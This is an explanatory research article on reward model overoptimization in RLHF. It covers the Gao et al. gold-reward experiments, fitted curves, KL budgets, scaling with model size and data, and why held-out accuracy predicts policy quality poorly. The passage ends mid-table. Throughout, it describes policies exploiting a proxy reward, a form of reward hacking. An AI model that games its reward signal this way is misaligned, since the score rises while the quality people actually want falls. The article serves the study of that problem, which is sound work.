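# Do better reward model representations delay overoptimization?

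## What is overoptimization, and what would count as delaying it?

Reward model overoptimization happens when developers train a language model too far toward high scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to estimate response quality. At first the score and the real quality of the responses rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

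The judge is a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. It learns from a limited set of human choices, so it scores some responses wrongly, and selecting more strongly for high scores can pick more of those responses. Overoptimization differs from overfitting. As Lambert (2026) roughly puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized model does improve at what it was scored on, but the score didn't quite measure what people wanted.

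Because overoptimization starts in the score, some researchers leave the optimizer alone and change the internal representation from which the reward model computes its score, hoping that quality will hold up for longer. How to judge whether this works depends a good deal on what "longer" means.

### From preference pairs to an optimized policy

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers fine-tune a language model on demonstrations until it can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Then they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's score.

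A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

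To turn such marks into scores, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three. Training therefore changes the reward model most on the pairs it currently gets wrong. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes neither. The scale has no natural zero, so anyone comparing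 two reward models has to choose one.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word, and attaching a reward head in its place. The network reads the prompt x and the response y and produces a vector φ(x, y), called the representation, which is typically its hidden state at the last token. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Liu and colleagues give the vector's length as 4,096 numbers. The reward head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

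The reward head can only use distinctions that the representation already carries. If a correct proof and a confident wrong one have the same vector, the head will give them the same score whatever its weights are. Training normally adjusts the network and the head together, but the loss is computed only on responses in the comparison data. It doesn't directly constrain how the network represents responses unlike those, and an optimized policy may produce many of them. Both problems are reasons to work on representations.

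Two common ways to optimize against the finished reward model are best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO). In best-of-n, developers sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly samples responses and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved by its KL divergence from the starting point. This is the average, over responses the optimized policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the original. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A KL of zero means the policy hasn't changed. At a KL of 5, the optimized policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 150 times as likely under the optimized policy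 as under the original.

With PPO, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so moving further from the original policy helps only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still subtracted this penalty in 2026.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

To see true quality rise and then fall, researchers have to measure it at many levels of optimization, for many reward models. This is very expensive with human raters. Every point on every curve comes from new responses that need their own labels, and it takes many labels to estimate preference rates reliably enough to detect the small differences between neighbouring points.

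Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a second reward model in place of people. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Because reward scores have no natural zero, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and they scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1.25 is therefore 1.25 standard deviations above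 the starting policy's average.

One prompt used by Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The proxy score rose while the gold score fell, which is overoptimization on a single prompt. But among 30,000, the top response was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Gold scores on individual prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only when they are averaged over many prompts.

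The riddle also shows the weak point of the method, which treats the gold reward as true by definition even though few people would rate the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that it might not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate with one another. The proxies and the gold model in their experiments share an architecture, and any mistake common to both would go undetected.

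The tradeoff has still seemed worthwhile for controlled comparisons. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to test a change to the representation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

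### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold reward well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted separately for each reward model and each method. Roughly, α sets how steeply quality rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

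The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d* = α/2β. Substituting d* into the formula gives the peak height, R* = α²/4β. A caption in the original paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The KL at the peak is the square of d*, or α²/4β².

Suppose a reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL is 6.25. We could improve the reward model by either raising α to 1.1 or cutting β to 0.15.

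| Best-of-n curve | KL at peak | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at KL 4 | Gold reward at KL 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| α = 1.1, β = 0.2 | 7.6 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| α = 1, β = 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Both changes make the peak later and higher, but in different proportions. Raising α by 10% increases both the height of the peak and the KL at which it occurs by 21%. Cutting β by 25% increases the height by a third and the KL by 78%. The two improved reward models are tied at a KL of 4, so an experiment that stopped there would show no difference between them, although they differ widely by a KL of 16.

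For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is R* = βd*. The exponential makes the peak's location sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are not comparable to the best-of-n coefficients, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 and has a height of 1.36. Reducing β by 10%, to 0.45, moves the peak to a KL of 11.5, an increase of 56%, but raises its height by only 12%. Under best-of-n, the same reduction would increase the KL at the peak by about 23%. Small errors in fitting an RL curve can therefore look like large shifts in the KL at which it peaks.

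Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but never makes it fall, so they associate it with α. They expect most of the fall to come from responses drifting away from the reward model's training data, and they link this effect to β. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. They did not measure the two effects separately, but if their interpretation is right, a representation that copes better with unfamiliar responses should mainly reduce β.

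The researchers found the formulas by trying out candidates, not by deriving them from theory. The best-of-n form passed a fair test, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and its prediction held up when they then ran n = 60,000. The RL form has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

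### How much pressure is n samples?

For best-of-n, researchers rarely estimate the KL from data. They calculate it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 5 nats for n = 405, about 8 for n = 8,192 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Because of the logarithm, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. In the worked example, the original reward model peaks at around 1,400 samples per prompt. The peak moves to about 5,200 with α raised and to about 180,000 with β cut.

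An experiment can miss overoptimization if it stops at too small an n. A researcher who stopped at n = 405 would see all three curves rise. At n = 8,192, the largest n in the sweep by Aouad and colleagues, the original curve would have dropped only 0.02 from its peak, which sampling noise could easily hide. The curve with the smaller β would still be rising.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula, which the literature had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n gets, best-of-n can do no more than pick the good output every time, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every possible response is so improbable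 that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. More precisely, if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long free-form answers can easily meet that condition. It is much more doubtful for a riddle whose natural answer is "A sponge", and there the horizontal axis is better read as a relabelling of n than as a measurement of KL divergence.

A given KL also doesn't mean the same amount of optimization pressure under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to go past it. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, while some small, targeted changes affect behaviour greatly. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher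 gold reward. A peak at a KL of 10 under PPO is therefore not evidence that a reward model resists overoptimization better than one that peaked at 6 under best-of-n. Comparing reward models requires holding the policy and the optimizer fixed.

### Four things "delay" can mean

Delaying overoptimization most literally means that the gold reward peaks at a larger KL. A later peak alone is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because the peak can also be lower. For example, a reward model with α = 0.7 and β = 0.11 reaches its maximum gold reward at a KL of 10.1, compared with 6.25 for the original model, but that maximum is 1.11, compared with the original's 1.25.

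"Later" also has to mean at a higher KL, not later in training. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when exploitation of a reward will first become detectable during RL training, uses "delay" to mean a later onset within the run. That is useful to know, but slower updates could also produce a later onset without any change to the reward model. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, a stronger KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not change the gold reward at any given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues did warn that their result could be sensitive to the training settings, so the question is still open.

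A higher peak means a better best policy, at whatever KL it occurs. The peak can rise without moving. For example, raising both coefficients by a fifth, to α = 1.2 and β = 0.24, keeps the peak at a KL of 6.25 but increases its height from 1.25 to 1.5. Height is what matters to a developer who can check true quality during optimization and keep the best version. Aouad and colleagues measure success by the largest gold reward they observe over all the values of n they tried. If a curve is still rising at the largest n, this figure is lower than the real peak.

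Many developers cannot check true quality that closely. They pick a KL budget or a number of training steps and hope it is about right, so a slower fall may be more useful to them than a higher peak. For best-of-n, the fitted parabola can be rewritten as R = R* − β(d − d*)², so the loss from overshooting the peak by a given amount depends only on β. Going 1.5 units of d too far loses 0.45 when β is 0.2 and 0.34 when β is 0.15. Raising α moves the peak outward but doesn't change how steeply the reward falls after it. Real curves need not be parabolas, and a gold reward can also level off after its peak.

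Some experiments report no fall in true reward within the range tested. These observations are incomplete, because the peak may lie just past the last point tested or far past it, or there may be no peak.

Overoptimization may never occur, because an imperfect proxy does not by itself force the gold reward down, although Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is always off by the same constant. Such a proxy still ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n against it cannot do systematic harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) sorts best-of-n curves into four types, one of which improves steadily.

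A finite experiment cannot distinguish a curve that never peaks from one that peaks beyond the measured range. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for best-of-n. For any curve measured up to some number of samples, another possible curve matches it as closely as you like over that range, then falls to the quality of a randomly chosen response. This can happen because best-of-n depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the reward model's scores. Suppose one response in 100,000 is worthless but outscores everything else. With 405 samples, such a response is selected about 0.4% of the time, far too rarely to noticeably lower the average quality. With 100,000 samples, it is selected 63% of the time.

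Their simulations include such a case. They drew the proxy's errors from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, for which their theory guarantees that the curve eventually falls. In the mildest version, a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, the curve rose until the test ended at n = 512.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of real reward models and tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. Performance rose and then clearly fell in only one combination, Eurus-RM-7B on a coding task, where correctness peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by about 6 percentage points by n = 32. Three other reward models reduced correctness on the same task from the second sample onward, so there was no peak to delay. But 32 samples amount to a KL of only about 2.5, and Gui and colleagues make no claims about how the curves that held up would behave at larger budgets.

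## How far do a larger reward model and more preference data move the peak?

Developers who want a more reliable reward model can already train a larger one or collect more comparisons. Both have delayed overoptimization in experiments, so they are the baseline for any method that works on representations. The gains grow slowly, roughly logarithmically, although the peak's height and location change at different rates.

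### Reward model size

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. If β reflects how badly a reward model handles unfamiliar responses, larger reward models handle them better.

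As in the earlier worked example, lowering β shifts the peak's location much faster than it raises the peak's height, and this effect grows as β falls. If another tenfold increase in parameters took β from 0.45 to 0.4 (an illustrative figure), the peak would move from a KL of 11.5 to 20.1, while its height would rise only from 1.53 to 1.79. The trend can't continue forever, since β would eventually reach zero and the formula would no longer have a peak.

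Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that larger reward models were also more robust when people supplied the labels. The researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies by PPO against reward models from one half and checked the results with reward models from the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the score from the reward model used for checking was lower. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one.

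This is weaker evidence about size than it looks. The researchers matched the policy's size to that of the reward model it was trained against, so both changed together. Language models with 52 billion parameters wrote almost all of the responses in the comparison data, so the small policies' text was unfamiliar to every reward model. The researchers also pointed out that reward models trained on the two halves may share mistakes.

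In a more recent experiment, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges are generative reward models, which read two stories and write down which is better instead of computing a score for each. The policy learned through online direct preference optimization, which keeps sampling pairs of responses from the current policy and makes the preferred ones more likely. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, used as the gold standard, rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, as in chess.

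With judges that gave only a verdict, the policy's peak rating was 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 for the 8-billion one and 1719 for the 14-billion one, so a judge larger than the policy still helped. With judges that reasoned before answering, the peak did not rise consistently with judge size; it was slightly higher for the 8-billion judge than for the 14-billion one. Raychev and colleagues fitted a gain of about 145 Elo points per doubling of judge size for verdict-only judges and 113 for reasoning judges, across all their combinations of judge and policy. A lead of 145 points means winning about 70% of comparisons.

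These fits use six coefficients for 16 configurations, each run once. The best policies peaked within the last 40 or so steps of runs lasting about 460, so longer training might have changed the peaks. The surviving KL measurements aren't reliable enough to locate the peaks in KL.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls the benefit of larger reward models for policy training "modest". That needn't contradict a gain of 145 points per doubling of parameters. Each further 145 points takes twice as many parameters as the last, so whether the gain seems large depends on the budget.

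### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that, as expected, more preference comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size, so there was no clear scaling law for data.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, from the 0.693 a model gets by scoring both responses equally, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, so the proxies needed new comparisons, not just more training steps. Larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons to get past this threshold, which is a little surprising if bigger pretrained networks start with better features. Gao and colleagues noted that some of their other internal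 results contradicted this finding.

Above the threshold, adding data may help more than enlarging the reward model. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) interprets one of their graphs as showing that doubling the data beats quadrupling the reward model. For example, a 680-million-parameter proxy trained on 16,000 comparisons outperforms a 3-billion-parameter proxy trained on 8,000. Those datasets are only a few times larger than the threshold, where extra comparisons probably help most, so this result may not hold at 90,000.

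Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. If so, developers could predict robustness without optimizing a policy, and a new representation would help to the extent that it lowered the loss. The researchers compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and described the result as "weak evidence" for the hypothesis. This comparison covers only one level of optimization pressure, a KL of about 5.9, and reward models that perform equally well there can still differ under stronger optimization.

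### A square-root-log law for data

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing law by studying a simplified selection problem. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. When the prompt arrives, the policy uses the comparisons to pick a relevant response, but on average it can move at most K nats from the starting policy. The starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning its choice of response carries no information about the rewards.

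However the policy uses the comparisons, its expected gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways, and whichever limit is lower applies.

The K term reflects how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. Under the starting policy, rewards are normally distributed around their mean with standard deviation σ. To raise the average reward, the policy has to shift probability towards high-reward outcomes, but very high rewards are so rare that concentrating on them increases KL quickly. A standard inequality limits the gain in average reward to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

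In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic team observed that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL and guessed that this line might be an upper limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved a √KL limit for rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution.

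The M term comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M of them. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so picking one outside this set gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing none of them.

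Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and keeps the best, much as in best-of-n. For a fixed p and large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The result also holds with noisy labels for large M.

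The table shows the ceiling for three amounts of relevant data. The third column gives the KL at which the limit on the gain switches from the KL budget to the data. The last column converts that KL into a number of best-of-n samples using the usual formula.

| pM | Ceiling on the gain | KL at which data becomes the limit | Best-of-n samples at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 | 5,400 |
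| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 12.2 | 540,000 |

The first tenfold increase in data raises the peak by 14%, and the second raises it by 11%. But the number of samples worth drawing grows tenfold each time.

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to set the budget K to about log(pM). A smaller budget misses gains that the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the advice is most useful for deciding how much to raise K as the dataset grows. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can raise it by about 2.3 nats.

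The theorem doesn't show gold reward falling beyond that point, though. In the proof, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder can't reduce the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off. Any fall must come from errors that trained reward models make and this ideal one doesn't.

### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found each proxy's highest observed gold reward. They fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to these maxima in ten settings, which differed in proxy size, label noise and optimization method. Each fit used ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The R², the share of the variation that the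 curve accounts for, ranged from about 0.95 to 0.99.

The results clearly rule out fast growth. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M) and 0.990 for log M, but only 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M), at 0.954 against 0.951. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit better than log M by a statistically significant margin.

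Curves that follow log M and √(log M) are hard to tell apart here because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the two curves meet at both ends of that range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They differ more beyond that range, where a further hundredfold increase in data would add 74% of the rise seen so far under log M, but 59% under √(log M).

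The gains may owe as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons, because each proxy saw 300 comparisons per prompt, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons also meant going from 2 prompts to 1,000. Growth may also look slower than it is if the proxies with the most data were still improving at 8,192 samples. Because the researchers fitted a and b freely, the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the multiples of σ in the table. They also did not fit a law for where the peak occurs, so the advice about K remains untested.

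Several of the theory's assumptions fail in the experiment. Gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. The starting policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been trained to make good answers more likely, so it was hardly reward-blind. The law still fitted well, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on these assumptions.

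It is less clear how far this result carries over to ordinary RLHF. Besides best-of-n, the researchers tried exponential tilting, which gives more weight to sampled responses with high proxy scores. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it only reweights the same 8,192 responses. A policy trained by PPO can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write, and a reward model may score those least accurately.

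This experiment also used no human labels, so it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Leo Gao, posting about the earlier paper as leogao, thought this gap could plausibly account for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

### Does a better representation act like more data?

In the formula for the ceiling, p and M appear only as a product. Aouad and colleagues describe p as "a notion of how well preference data generalizes across prompts" and say it isn't central to their analysis. Their description suggests that if a better representation let the reward model apply each comparison to twice as many prompts, it would double p and raise the ceiling as much as doubling the data would. They don't draw this inference themselves. Starting from pM = 1,000, the ceiling would rise by only about 4%, from 3.90σ to 4.07σ.

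*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) set a precedent for measuring representations in units of data. It estimated how much extra Python code a model trained from scratch would need to match one first trained on ordinary text. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training was worth about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. In the paper's fit, this multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6 when the amount of Python increases tenfold. The paper measured how well models predict code, which is quite different from judging responses under optimization.

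Even a multiplier of 1,000, which would take pM from 100 to 100,000, raises the ceiling only from 3.3σ to 4.9σ, or by about half. Developers with very few comparisons might gain more than the formula predicts, because it omits the threshold that Gao and colleagues found at around 2,000 comparisons. A representation that got a reward model past that threshold could turn a nearly useless score into a useful one.

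The problem with this reading is that the theory doesn't model what representations do. It assumes that every response's reward is independent of all the others, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. If this were literally true, the proxies of Aouad and colleagues should have achieved almost no gain, since the test used new prompts and new responses. They did achieve a gain, presumably because neural networks treat similar responses similarly. The parameter p represents that ability but doesn't explain it.

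A representation might therefore help in ways that the formula excludes. Suppose the gold reward depended on just ten features, and the representation contained exactly those ten. With enough comparisons, the reward head could learn ten nearly correct weights and score every response accurately, including responses unlike any it had seen. The limit from data would disappear, and only K would remain. Real reward models didn't improve this much as their data grew, but Aouad and colleagues were adding data to ordinary reward models, so their results don't show how much a different representation would have gained.

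The location of the peak could also respond more strongly than its height. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal distributions. If correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones have the larger spread (σ_w > σ_c), best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

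n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

When the means are 1 apart and the spreads differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. Widening the gap between the means by 10% raises n* to 16,000. Keeping the original means but reducing the difference in spreads to 0.2 raises it to about 270,000. This crossover is only a rough guide to where the peak falls, but it shows how a representation that gave fewer wrong answers extreme scores might delay overoptimization considerably, perhaps with a much smaller improvement at the peak.

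Researchers could test the effective-data reading by training reward models with two different representations on the same growing sets of comparisons, then plotting peak gold reward against log M. If the better representation acts like multiplying the data by a fixed factor, the two curves will have the same shape and be separated by a constant horizontal shift. If the shift grows with M, the representation is doing more than that. Developers could also use the shift to estimate how many extra comparisons an ordinary reward model would need to catch up, and weigh that against the cost of collecting them.

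## Why can a more accurate reward model fail to produce a better policy?

Optimizing a policy against every new reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly judge reward models by held-out accuracy, the share of unseen response pairs that a model ranks correctly. Higher accuracy often leads to a better policy. But accuracy weights every test pair equally, while optimization favors the responses with the highest scores, including any that score far too high. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, and in reinforcement learning that distance affects how fast the policy changes.

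### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One in 1,000 samples is instead confident nonsense with a gold reward of −3. Reward model A gives every ordinary response exactly its gold reward, but scores the nonsense above everything else.

About 0.2% of random pairs contain one nonsense response and one ordinary one, so A ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. If the test responses come from other models that never write this kind of nonsense, A ranks 100% correctly.

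Reward model B adds independent, normally distributed noise to every gold reward, with the same variance as the gold rewards. It ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. The table shows the average gold reward when each reward model picks the best of n responses.

| Samples (n) | KL by the usual formula | Chance that A picks nonsense | Gold reward with A (99.8% accurate) | Gold reward with B (75% accurate) |
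|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −0.71 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | −3.00 | 2.72 |

A is the better choice at 10 and 100 samples, but it is far worse at 1,000. B makes many more mistakes, but they aren't concentrated among the responses it ranks highest, so the gold reward of the response it selects keeps rising with more samples.

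Accuracy also penalizes mistakes that hardly matter. A reward model might rank every pair of responses correctly except when both are in the worse half, which it orders at random. A quarter of random pairs are like this, and it gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Yet when picking the best of 16 samples, it chooses the same response as a perfect reward model unless all 16 come from the worse half, which happens about once in 65,000 prompts.

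### How well accuracy predicts the policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. They optimized policies by best-of-n and by PPO with no KL penalty, then divided each policy's gain in gold reward by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

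Accuracy was a useful but imprecise predictor of this ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get if it always ranked second.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if every proxy were like B, with gold reward of standard deviation σ_r plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. They solved for accuracy numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

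accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ_r/σ)/π

share of the proxy's gain that is real = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²)

About a tenth of the rise in proxy score is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy alone would predict the result of best-of-n, but the measured results included clear outliers. With one reward model as the gold standard, gold scores hardly dropped as n increased. With another, trained with 15% of its labels flipped, they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some proxies were about as accurate in both cases.

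How well accuracy predicted policy performance also depended on the test pairs. For PPO, it predicted results best when the preferred response came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs from the middle and lower ranks gave better predictions. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to judge the best responses correctly. But their reward models differed only in label noise, and changing the representation might produce different kinds of error.

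*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared many more reward models, using 113 of them to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Benchmark scores and task performance had a correlation of 0.87. But picking the best of 16 responses amounts to a KL of only 1.8, where reward model A would also look excellent.

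Accuracy was less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and decent reward models all raised it to roughly 60, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but "not sufficient". They reported the best checkpoint they found for each reward model, so their comparison covers peak performance and can't distinguish a policy that collapsed soon afterwards from one that stayed near its peak.

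*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, used nine reward models to choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a policy on each set of choices with direct preference optimization. Human raters judged the policies, casting 12,190 votes. Of the measures compared on human preference pairs, accuracy best predicted the policies' ratings. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted them better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues think this is because a policy can exploit weakness in any domain. The experiment was a gentler test than PPO because all the responses came from the starting policy, so training couldn't lead a policy to new errors in the reward model.

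*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four generative reward models by training the same 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 100 steps, changing only the reward model. Each reward model critiques two responses before choosing one. In the paper's own method, a second model learns from 12,000 human critiques which points a good critique should cover, and the reward model earns extra reward for covering them. Of the other three reward models, one was trained on correct verdicts alone, and two were trained with RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, earlier methods that also use human critiques.

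| Reward model | Mean score on seven reward model benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
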